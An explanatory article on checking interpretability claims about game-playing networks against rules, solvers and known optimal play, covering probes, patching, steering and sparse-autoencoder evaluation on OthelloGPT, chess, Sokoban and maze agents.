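# Using game rules, solvers and known optimal play to check interpretability claims about agents

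## What a game can tell us about the network that plays it

Interpretability researchers in AI try to work out what the numbers computed inside a trained neural network represent, and which of them the network's answer depends on. They make claims such as "this network keeps track of the board" or "this network is planning". Such claims are hard to check in a language model because nobody has an independent record of what the model should be tracking as it writes. They are easier to check in games, where the rules determine the position after any sequence of moves. For some games, a computer can also find the best move with certainty, and the designer of an artificial environment knows where they placed the reward.

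Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent (a trained network that chooses moves) that plays Sokoban on an 8×8 grid with four boxes. For each square, they trained a small classifier to predict from the network's internal numbers whether the agent will later push a box off that square, and in which direction. When these predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they tend to run from boxes to targets and look very much like a plan.

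The arrows a classifier reads from a network's internal numbers can look like a plan even if the network isn't following one. The classifier might have learned to guess sensible routes from the layout of walls and boxes, which the internal numbers surely contain. The network might contain the information without using it to pick a move. People are also good at seeing routes in a scatter of arrows. Looking at more arrows can't rule out these explanations. Researchers need to compare the arrows with a correct answer from outside the network, then alter the network to see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

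### Reading and editing a network

A game-playing network usually has one or both of two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy gives each available move a probability, such as 0.7 for taking a rook, 0.2 for a king move, and the remainder spread over the other moves. The value is a single number estimating how well the position will turn out, often on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Chess programs normally use both to guide a search through future positions. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied only the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, without the search, so that any look-ahead they found had to happen inside the network.

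Activations are the intermediate numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network in which a single layer has 128 grids of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 numbers.

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that a researcher trains to predict some property of the position from those activations. The Sokoban arrows come from one of the simplest kinds. At each layer, the network keeps a list *g* of 32 activations for every square of the board. The probe has five possible outputs (up, down, left, right, never), and each output *k* has its own list of 32 weights, *w*ₖ. The probe computes the five scores *w*ₖ · *g* and returns the output with the highest score. With only 160 weights in all, it has little capacity to solve Sokoban by itself.

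Unlike a probe, which only reads activations, an intervention is a deliberate change to the activations or weights, made to see how behaviour changes. Mini and colleagues, for instance, set one of 32,768 activations to +5.5, let the network finish its computation, and watched where the agent walked.

Activation patching is an intervention that replaces some of a network's activations on one position with its activations on another. In one chess puzzle that Jenner and colleagues used, the only winning move is knight to g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White then mates with a rook on h4. They ran the network on this "clean" position and on a "corrupted" copy with one small change, such as an added or missing piece. They then overwrote the activations of one square in one layer of the clean run with those from the corrupted run, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much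 less likely the network became to choose the winning move. A large drop means that the choice depended on information in the overwritten activations. Patching can also be done in the other direction, which tests something different, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run shows which ones were necessary for the original behaviour, while copying clean activations into a corrupted run shows which ones are enough to restore it.

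A steering vector is a direction in activation space that a researcher adds or subtracts to change a network's behaviour in a particular way. Mini and colleagues ran their network on a maze containing cheese, the agent's reward, and then on the same maze without it. They subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get a steering vector *v*. Replacing the activations *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α = −1, subtracts what the cheese contributed.

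### The games

Seven kinds of game and puzzle supply most of the evidence:

- Chess: two sides on an 8×8 board, each trying to trap the other's king.
- Go: players place stones on a grid, usually 19×19, to surround territory. It was the hard case for computers until DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, a match with which Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, opens his textbook.
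- Hex: players fill cells of a hexagonal grid, each trying to join their own two opposite edges. One of them always succeeds, so there are no draws.
- Othello: a new disc turns over the opposing discs it traps in a line, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. Much of the work concerns OthelloGPT, which *From States to Dynamics* (2026) describes as a transformer (the type of network behind language models) trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input is a list of moves and never a picture of the board.
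- Connect Four: players drop discs into seven columns of six cells, and four in a line wins.
- Sokoban: no opponent, only boxes, targets and walls. It is PSPACE-complete, which places it among problems for which nobody has a method that stays fast as the levels grow.
- Maze tasks: an agent walks through a randomly generated maze towards a reward.

### Where the right answers come from

A probe's label is the answer that a researcher trains it to give. A ground-truth label is correct for the position and is calculated without using the network's activations. Labels for a game can come from five sources, which differ in what they are correct about.

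The rules are the easiest source of labels to use. A short program can replay the moves of an Othello game and work out what is on every square, whose turn it is and which moves are legal. These labels are exact and take very little computation, so a researcher can generate millions of them. They cover only what the rules determine, such as whether a square is occupied, and not whether occupying it was a good idea.

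A solver is a program that returns a provably best move or result. One standard method starts from finished games and works backwards. A position is a win for the player to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. If no move wins but at least one draws, the position is a draw. Otherwise it is a loss. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, applied this method to all of Connect Four in 47 hours on one processor core with 128 GB of memory, and the resulting table is 89.6 GB. It holds only wins, draws and losses, so Böck added a search to find the fastest win. An older solver by Pascal Pons also gives the exact distance to the end of the game, which is why *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) treats it as a stronger standard than the corresponding Hex solver.

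Connect Four has about 4.5 × 10¹² positions. For much larger games, the time and memory needed for exact results grow quickly. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that perfect play in Othello ends in a draw, but the game has roughly 10²⁸ positions, too many to store a result for each. In chess, exact results come from endgame tablebases, which cover every position with few enough pieces left. The seven-piece tables took five months to generate and needed a machine with 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory, according to *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement by the free chess site Lichess. With eight pieces there are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal positions. The partial set described in Lichess' *Op1* covers about 1.3 per cent of them in 63 tebibytes, and Lichess does not expect a full set soon. A researcher who wants proved values for chess therefore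 has to work with endgames.

Solver labels are also limited because they describe the game, and an agent may do something else. More computing power doesn't fix this. If the question is what the agent intends, a better label may be what it later does. Bush and colleagues labelled their Sokoban squares this way. They let the agent play a level to the end, then marked, for each moment, where it would later push the boxes. This required running the agent for 3,000 episodes to train the probes and 1,000 to test them. The labels record the agent's behaviour exactly, even when it blunders, but they are a less reliable record of its intentions. If an agent plans one route and switches halfway, the positions before the switch are labelled with the second route, even though the agent was still planning to take the first.

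Chess players also talk about things like king safety and mobility, which the rules do not define. Engines (strong game-playing programs whose judgements nobody has proved correct) have long contained formulas for them, because the traditional engine scores a position by adding up such terms. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used these terms as labels for a network that had learned chess purely by playing against itself. Computing them takes a tiny fraction of a second per position. But McGrath and colleagues themselves describe the engine versions as simplified forms of the human concepts, and that makes them proxy labels, computable stand-ins for something without an exact definition. If a probe fails to match an engine's king-safety score, the network may know nothing about king safety, or it may have a better idea of it than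 the programmer who wrote the formula. (Some terms are safer than others. Whether a pawn is "passed", with no enemy pawn able to stop it, is a plain fact about the board. Others, like "initiative", hardly have a formula at all.)

In the maze task, the designers chose where to put the cheese and gave the agent a reward of +10 for reaching it, so they know exactly where the reward is. The maze has no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path to the cheese and one correct first step. But the designers can't tell from these settings what the agent learned to seek. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares. An agent that had learned to go to the cheese would have earned much the same reward as one that had learned to go to the top right, so telling them apart requires a maze with the cheese outside that area.

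### True, encoded and used

Suppose a probe on a Connect Four network predicts that the player to move can force a win. Papers do not always distinguish three claims about such a result. The first is that the position really is a win, which a solver can check. The second is that the network encodes this fact, meaning that a probe can recover it from the activations in positions the probe was not trained on. The third is that the network uses the fact, meaning that its choice of move would change if the activations that encode it were different.

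The claim that a network "encodes" something is ambiguous. In Connect Four, the board already determines who is winning, so a powerful enough classifier could work out the answer from the raw board without the network. The network's processing adds no information to the input, but it can arrange the information so that a simple probe can extract it. This is why probes are kept small, and why Bush and colleagues trained the same probes on the raw Sokoban board for comparison. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little until one knows how well simple inputs predict the same label. A high score may only reflect how easily the label can be predicted from the input.

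The gap between encoded and used shows up in a network small enough to work through by hand, which comes from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). It takes three digits *i*, *j* and *k* and outputs their sum. It has three internal units:

- unit 1 computes *i* + *j*
- unit 2 computes *i* + *j* + *k*
- unit 3 computes *k*

The output is a weighted sum of the three units' values, with weights 0, 1 and 0. For the input (3, 4, 2), the units hold 7, 9 and 2, so the output is 0·7 + 1·9 + 0·2 = 9.

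A probe on unit 1 recovers *i* + *j* perfectly, but the network never uses this sum, because unit 1 has an output weight of zero. Patching shows this. If we take the value of unit 1 from a different input, (5, 4, 2), where it is 9, and copy it into the original run, the original output of 9 does not change. Copying unit 2 instead changes the output to 11. With only the probe result, we might have wrongly reported that the network first adds *i* and *j* and then adds *k*, since the partial sum is correct arithmetic and a natural step towards the answer.

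Activations in a trained network may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, so they recommend treating a successful probe as a source of hypotheses to test by intervention. One option, from *Amnesic Probing* (2020), is to delete the property the probe detects. If *w* is the direction the probe reads, one replaces the activations *h* by *h* − (*h* · *w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*, which leaves the probe nothing to read along *w*, and checks whether behaviour suffers. If it does, that is some evidence that the network uses the property, though the deletion may have damaged other information that shares the direction. If behaviour doesn't change, the network may still use the property, because there may be a second copy elsewhere.

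A big enough push along almost any direction might upset an agent's play, so a change in behaviour after steering is weak evidence by itself. Bush and colleagues therefore compared their interventions with pushes of similar size along random directions. In a game, researchers can also predict the specific change beforehand. For example, column 2 might be the only winning move in one Connect Four position, and column 5 the only winning move in another. If some set of activations represents the winning column, patching it from the first position into the second should make the agent choose column 2. A switch to any other column would count against the claim.

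A network can also rely on false information about the game. For example, an agent may evaluate a lost position as won and choose its moves accordingly. If a probe outputs "winning" for that position, it matches the agent's evaluation, but a researcher who scores the probe only against the solver will count the output as a mistake.

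## Testing whether a network represents the board

OthelloGPT is a useful test case for the claim that a network represents a board, because its only input is a list of moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it to predict the next move. It has eight layers, each producing 512 activations per move. It started from random weights, with no information about the rules or which squares are neighbours. Training reduced the share of top predictions that were illegal from 93.29 per cent to 0.01 per cent.

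OthelloGPT is a sequence model, not an agent trained on rewards, and its training games consist of random moves, so it had no strategy to imitate. It could in principle have memorised games. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removes a quarter of the game tree. This copy's error rate on ordinary test games was only 0.02 per cent, so it can't have been repeating games from its training data. It might still have been using rules of thumb about which squares tend to follow which, without keeping track of the board.

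### Replaying the game and training the probes

The labels come from replaying each game. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White with discs on D5 and E4. Suppose the players choose C5, C4, E3 and C6. White's discs on C4 and C6 trap the black disc on C5, so it turns white. The move list records only that Black played on C5, so one has to work out the flips to get the right colour.

Li and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to predict from the activations whether the square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, misclassifying 20.4 to 23.1 per cent of squares depending on the layer. As a baseline, Li and colleagues trained the same probes on an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights, and those misclassified 26.7 to 28.9 per cent.

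A probe on a random network gets more than 70 per cent of the board right because random weights still pass on a scrambled version of the input. Whether a square is occupied depends only on whether somebody has played there, and a linear probe can read that from the scrambled moves. Averaged over a game, about 46 per cent of squares are empty. A probe that found all of these and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right on 46 + 54/2 = 73 per cent of squares, which is roughly the accuracy on the untrained network. The linear probes on the trained network did only a little better.

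Li and colleagues then tried a nonlinear probe with two layers. Its error rate fell to 1.7 per cent at the network's seventh layer, compared with 26.2 per cent for the same kind of probe on the untrained network. This was their main evidence that OthelloGPT represents the board. But a nonlinear probe can do some computation of its own, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book-length survey, raises the possibility that the probe, rather than the network, computed the board. The result from the untrained network is evidence against this, since the probe couldn't compute the board accurately from that network's activations. It isn't conclusive, because training might have arranged the moves in a way that let the probe finish a calculation the network had only begun.

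### Black and white, or mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of this doubt by labeling each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. The disc on C5 in the example stays black for three moves, but its relative label goes from "yours" to "mine" and back to "yours" because the turn changes.

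Labelling discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, instead of by colour, makes a big difference to what a linear probe can recover. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when *m* × *t* = 1. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, so if the network encodes *m* and *t* along separate directions, the probe can't multiply them to get the colour, though a two-layer probe can.

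On the network Li and colleagues used, linear probes with black/white/empty labels were at most 75.0 per cent accurate. With mine/yours/empty labels, accuracy rose from 90.9 per cent at the start of the network to 99.6 per cent near the end. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported almost the same range, 90.8 to 99.5 per cent, and found that the mine/yours/empty labels also worked on a single-layer version. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found further support in other language models, using a different method.

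The untrained baseline in Nanda and colleagues' paper is less convincing because it is so low that almost any probe looks good next to it. It scores 34 to 37 per cent, whereas Li and colleagues' untrained network scored 71 to 73 per cent, and calling every square empty scores about 46 per cent. A better baseline in Nanda and colleagues' paper is to guess the most common state of each square at each move number, which is right 61.8 per cent of the time.

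### Editing the board

A probe with 99.6 per cent accuracy shows that the board is encoded, but the network might not use it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) sets out a stricter criterion from recent philosophical work. To count as a representation of something, a feature must play a causal role in the relevant behaviour, and the network's use of it must help to explain why the behaviour succeeds. Othello allows a direct test of this. If the network uses an internal board to pick its moves, changing one disc on that board should change its predictions to the moves that are legal on the altered board.

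Li and colleagues did this as follows:

1. They ran OthelloGPT on an unfinished game and chose a disc to change, say from white to black.
2. At the fourth layer, they adjusted the activations *x* for the latest move until the probe gave the new colour. Each adjustment was *x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*, where *L* measures how far the probe's output is from the desired board and α sets the size of the step.
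3. They ran the next layer and adjusted its output too, and so on to the last layer. Otherwise later layers would have brought back the old board from activations that nobody had edited.
4. They counted the *N* legal moves on the edited board, took the network's *N* most probable moves, and added up the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed.

The average was 2.68 errors per position without editing and 0.12 with it. Both lists contain *N* moves, so each wrong move counts as two errors, one for including it and one for the legal move it displaced. An average of 0.12 means about one wrong move in every 17 positions. Li and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and editing reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards are especially good evidence because the network can't have learned which moves usually follow them.

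The mine/yours probes make the edit much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for the new state, *x*′ = *x* + α*p*, at every layer. This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. The network's later computation therefore responds as predicted to a direction found only by reading activations.

However, the network may not rely only on its internal board to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in the game most squares are full, and a growing share of the empty ones are legal, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing still worked in this part of the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that OthelloGPT has several mechanisms for finding legal moves,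 and that the board is part of one of them.

### What a probe score is worth

One way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself is to give it a task that the network can't have solved. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this for probes that predict parts of speech. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which the word keeps wherever it appears, so a probe can only learn the labels by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe and a nonlinear probe were almost equally accurate on the real task, at 97.2 and 97.3 per cent. On the control task, the linear probe scored 71.2 per cent and the nonlinear probe 92.8, so their selectivities were 26.0 and 4.5.

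*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control is too unlike the real task. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but its control label never changes, so the best possible model for the control task only memorises labels. Some newer controls keep more of the real task's structure. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes language models at successive positions in a chain of reasoning, and one of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. A probe can still exploit differences in success rate between positions, but the content of a particular state doesn't help it. The equivalent in Othello would be to shuffle a square's labels among games at the same move number.

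Control tasks measure what the probe can memorise. They don't measure how much of the answer was already obvious from the input, which is what Garg set out to calculate. The floor is the best score that a set of predictors can reach from some declared simple inputs, *O*. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input, *I*. The headroom is the gap between them. For a numerical target *T*, these have exact definitions in terms of how much of the variance in *T* the inputs can explain:

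floor = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *O*)] / Var(*T*)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *I*)] / Var(*T*)

For categories such as the state of a square, Garg uses accuracy instead. The normalised score is

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 0 when the probe does no better than the simple inputs and 1 when it captures everything that can be recovered from the full input. With a ceiling of 1, a probe score of 0.6 gives U = 0.5 if the floor is 0.2 and U = 0 if the floor is 0.6. For some targets, the simple inputs already reach the ceiling. In Othello, for example, a square outside the centre is empty exactly when nobody has played there, so even a perfect probe for empty squares recovers nothing that can't be read directly from the move list.

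Othello suits this method because the moves determine the board, so the ceiling is exactly 1. For the floor, Garg added simple inputs in stages. The first stage uses only the square and the move number. The second adds whether one of the last four moves was on that square, and how far the square is from the latest move. The third adds who placed the disc and how long ago, but leaves out flips. In the four-move game, it would show that Black placed a disc on C5, but not that White captured it.

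| Labels and probe | Accuracy | U, floor from square and move number (0.62) | U, adding recent moves (0.66) | U, adding who placed each disc (0.80–0.81) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty, linear | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.24 | −0.30 |
| Black/white/empty, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Mine/theirs/empty, linear | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

A predictor that knows who placed each disc but ignores flipping gets 0.80 of the board right, which is the floor for the black/white labels. The linear black/white probe does worse, at 0.74, so U = (0.74 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = −0.30. For the mine/theirs labels, the floor is 0.81 and the linear probe reaches 0.99 (0.986 before rounding), which Garg reports as 92 per cent of the headroom.

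The figure of −0.30 makes the probe look slightly worse than it should, because the floor came from a nonlinear predictor and the probe was linear. When Garg used linear methods for both, the floor dropped to 0.76 and U rose to −0.07, but the conclusion stayed the same. Adding the network's activations to the information about who placed each disc lowered a linear probe's accuracy by 0.001 for black/white labels and raised it by 0.18 for mine/theirs labels.

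The negative score applies to linear black/white probes, which Li and colleagues had already reported as a failure. They based their claim on the nonlinear probe. Garg's nonlinear probe recovers only 45 per cent of the headroom, but Garg trained it on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original work, and describes the result as a lower bound. The original probe's accuracy of 98.3 per cent would give U of about 0.92 against the same floor, assuming that the two sets of test games are similar.

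So the claim that OthelloGPT represents the board still holds, and its strongest version uses the relative labels, where a linear probe recovers nearly everything that flips contribute. The editing results don't depend on the floor. A linear black/white score in the seventies no longer counts as evidence, however far above chance it is. The 92 per cent could also fall, because Garg's richest floor leaves out flips, and one that estimated them with rules of thumb would be higher.

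### Changing the rules

If a network calculates flips, then changing the flipping rule should change its board even when the moves stay the same. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) created variants of Othello to study this in *MetaOthello*. In one, NoMidFlip, a move that traps a row of discs turns over only the two at the ends. They trained networks of OthelloGPT's size on an equal mix of ordinary Othello and one variant. Many move lists are legal in both games but lead to different boards, and the input doesn't identify the game. A floor based on who placed each disc can't distinguish these boards.

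Chawla and colleagues found that the network uses a largely shared board for both games, rather than a separate one for each in separate parts of its activations. They trained one set of linear probes on ordinary Othello and another on NoMidFlip, and the two sets had very similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in early and late layers (1 means identical). More importantly, the probe directions from one game could edit the board in the other nearly as well as that game's own probes.

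The network still has to predict different moves when the two boards differ. Chawla and colleagues traced these differences in prediction to a small set of components in layers 4 and 5, which respond on the squares where the two games disagree. On ambiguous move lists, moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 48 per cent of the probability that the network put on moves legal in just one of the games. Pushing these components towards ordinary Othello raised this share to 68 per cent, and pushing them towards NoMidFlip cut it to 1 per cent. Pushing another component in layer 5 in the same way had no effect.

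A second variant, DelFlank, removes trapped discs from the board instead of turning them over, and also changes the starting position and the rule for legal moves. Chawla and colleagues expect only about 19 in 20 million random DelFlank games to be legal in ordinary Othello too after ten moves. On longer move sequences that are legal in both games, probes recovered the ordinary board with about 99 per cent accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67 per cent, although the DelFlank probes did well on typical DelFlank games. Both boards are correct according to the rules, but the network accurately represents only the far more probable one. Pushing the activations towards DelFlank at layer 2 raised accuracy on the DelFlank board from 67 to 77 per cent, so the loss is partly reversible.

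A board probe trained on typical games can't reveal this, because its average accuracy can be near-perfect even when the board is largely missing in a rare class of positions. The results come from small networks, though, and Chawla and colleagues trained each one only once.

### Breaking the rules

A board probe also reveals little about how the network gets from one position to the next. *From States to Dynamics* cites work by Vafa and colleagues on the version of OthelloGPT trained on human championship games. That network predicted a move after one opening but not after another, even though both led to the same board. When an opponent replaced a small fraction of the network's moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid.

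In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba studied the network trained on random games. When it generated 1,000 games by sampling its own moves, 885 were legal throughout. To test whether its activations track the effect of a single move, they took the same position and compared a move that flips exactly one disc with another legal move that leaves that disc alone. The probe's scores for the disc's owner differed by about 14 logits (a logit is the raw score that a probe converts into a probability). This is stronger evidence of updating than average accuracy, because the two games are identical up to the last move.

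The network saw no illegal moves in training, so training did not require it to recognize them. To test how it reacts to one, the researchers took real games and replaced a single move in each with an illegal one. A move can be illegal because the square is occupied, because it traps no discs, or because it would trap discs only on the opponent's turn. A linear probe on the activations at that move separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen illegal move a higher "illegal" score than a randomly chosen legal one, so guessing would give 0.5.

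A second probe, which also classified the type of violation, did worst on moves to occupied squares. This is surprising because these moves are the easiest to detect from the input, where the same square appears twice in the list. In Garg's terms, there is no headroom for this type of violation, and the probe falls below the floor. The other two types are more informative because detecting them requires the current colours of the discs.

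The researchers also built a detector that needs no labelled violations. It measures how far the activations move between consecutive turns, ‖*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁‖, and compares this distance with the norm for that stage of a legal game. The distance tends to shrink from an illegal move onwards. The detector's AUROC was 0.68, or about 0.75 when they measured distance in the features of one kind of sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features out of many). At the best threshold for the raw activations, it flagged 37 per cent of legal moves. Nobody has yet shown that any of these signals affects what OthelloGPT plays. The obvious test is to push the activations towards "illegal" and see what happens to the predictions, which the researchers leave for future work.

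### Chess from text, and networks that see the board

Random games are unusually clean training data, and Nanda and colleagues' linear method had given poor results on the OthelloGPT trained on championship games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that its roughly 130,000 human games were too few. He trained transformers to predict the next character in the text of 16 million human chess games. Linear probes with relative labels identified the contents of each square with 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.7 per cent on an untrained network.

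Karvonen edited the network's activations to delete a piece it was about to move, leaving the text unchanged. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal on the board without that piece from 40.5 to 92.0 per cent. Most of the illegal moves made without the edit were attempts to move the missing piece. But removing one pawn also made the network's record of the other pawns less distinct. Because the games came from people trying to win, the activations also carried information about the players' skill. Adding a "high skill" direction raised the larger network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess engine Stockfish from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent, in games that started with 20 random moves.

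These chess networks are sequence models trained to predict text, whereas agents trained on rewards usually receive the position itself as input, as AlphaZero does. The input already gives the contents of each square, so the baseline score for a probe of those contents is 1 and the probe cannot improve on it. A probe of such an agent needs a target that takes some computation to derive from the position, such as which side can force a win.

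## Scoring automatically discovered features against board facts

A probe can only find a property that somebody has already thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but it produces thousands of features, and people then have to try to work out what each one means. In a network trained on ordinary text, it is hard to tell whether an autoencoder has found the right features, because nobody has a list of them. In chess and Othello, researchers can write at least part of that list, since a short program can test whether a knight is on f3 or a king is in check.

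### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let *x* be the activations at one point in a network, such as one layer of OthelloGPT after a move. A standard sparse autoencoder computes a list of feature activations *f*, and from these an approximate copy of *x*:

*f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *D f* + *b*

*E* and *D* are tables of learned weights, *b* and *c* are learned offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. Each feature has its own direction of length 1 in *D*. Apart from the offset, the copy is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. Training minimises

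‖*x* − *x̂*‖ + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises feature activity, so most features are zero on any one position. Researchers hope that if the network encodes "white knight on f3" along some direction, the autoencoder will give that direction its own feature.

The autoencoder's sparsity penalty doesn't guarantee that each feature will match a single board fact. Suppose the network encodes a knight on f3 and a pawn on e4 along two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. When both pieces are present, two separate features incur a penalty of 2λ. One combined feature, pointing halfway between the two directions, has an activation of √2 and incurs a penalty of only about 1.41λ. If the pieces often appear together, the penalty can favor merging them even though the network represents them separately.

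This may partly explain why an early test went badly. In 2024, researchers trained their own copy of OthelloGPT and used probes to confirm that it encoded 180 board facts, each stating that a certain square was empty, the current player's or the opponent's. They then trained an autoencoder with 1,024 features and looked for single features that detected these facts with an AUROC above 0.9. They found such features for only 9 of the 180 facts, all about whether a square was empty, which anyone can read off the move list. Training the autoencoder differently and on earlier layers raised the count to 33. The network was also fairly weak, with an error rate of 5 per cent on legal moves.

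### Coverage and board reconstruction

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of check into two scores. They trained more than 500 autoencoders on each of two networks, OthelloGPT and the chess network from Karvonen's earlier paper. They wrote each board fact as a function that takes a position and returns 1 or 0. Piece placement in chess needs 768 of these functions, for 12 kinds of piece on 64 squares, and Othello needs 128. A second group of chess functions covers facts that matter for play, such as checks, pins and forks.

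To compare a feature with a fact, they counted the feature as "on" when its activation exceeded a fraction *t* of its highest value in the data. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 positions have a white knight on f3, and that a feature is on in 150 positions, 144 of which have the knight. Its precision is the share of its "on" positions that have the knight, 144/150 = 0.96. Its recall is the share of knight positions in which it is on, 144/200 = 0.72. The F1 score combines the two:

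F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.82

Coverage is the F1 score of the best single feature for each fact, averaged over all the facts. Karvonen and colleagues calculated coverage for values of *t* from 0 to 0.9 and kept the best result. A coverage of 1 would mean that every fact has a feature that detects it perfectly.

Board reconstruction combines the predictions of several features. On 1,000 games, the researchers labelled each feature with every fact it detected with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predicted a fact whenever any feature with that label was on. The knight feature has a precision of 0.96, so it gets the knight label. Suppose a second feature is on in 46 other positions, and 45 of these have the knight. Together the two features find 189 of the 200 knights with 7 false alarms, which raises F1 to 0.95. Coverage still counts only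 the first feature's F1 of 0.82. The published reconstruction score applies F1 to whole boards. If a board has 20 pieces to find and the features predict 18, of which 17 are right, the score is 2 × 17/(18 + 20) = 0.89.

The best results for piece placement were:

| Score | Autoencoder, untrained network | Autoencoder, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
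| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many features represent a configuration, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Such a feature is precise about both pieces but misses every position that has only one of them. This also makes the 9 out of 180 result less damning, since that test looked for single features and information about the rest of the board may have been spread over several.

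The exact scores are less certain than they appear in the table. A breakdown by concept in the same paper gives the chess scores as 0.41 and 0.67 instead of 0.48 and 0.85. For Othello, *From States to Dynamics* points out that the scoring code divides by 192 facts although only 128 of them can score above zero, so coverage can't exceed 0.667. If the published 0.52 came from the same calculation, the average over the 128 facts is 0.78.

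### What the scores leave out

Karvonen and colleagues excluded chess pieces still on their starting squares from their scoring. An autoencoder on the first layer, where probes find very little information about the board, had a reconstruction score of 0.52 with those pieces included and 0.01 without them. Early in a game most pieces haven't moved, so knowing how far the text has got is enough to guess much of the board. Including the unmoved pieces therefore raises what Garg calls the floor. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, found no equivalent control in the language-model benchmarks it discusses.

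The other chess facts have floors too, and the best features on an untrained network give a rough idea of them:

| Fact about the player to move | Linear probe, F1 | Best feature, F1 | Best feature on untrained network, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Can give check next move | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
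| Has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Has a pinned piece | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The "queen" feature's score of 0.96 means very little, because an untrained network gives 0.93. The 0.54 for being able to give check also means very little, because a feature that is always on could score almost as high. Such a feature has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to *p*, the share of positions where the fact holds, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which is 0.52 if *p* is 0.35. The feature for being in check has a perfect score, but it may only be detecting the plus sign that marks a check in chess notation, which the network reads shortly before. The untrained network's low score doesn't rule this out.

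On forks and pins, the probes do badly too, so the network may not represent these concepts in a form that an autoencoder could find. Karvonen and colleagues report probe scores below 0.95 for 6 of the 15 concepts in their breakdown. A low coverage score on those concepts can't be attributed to the autoencoder alone.

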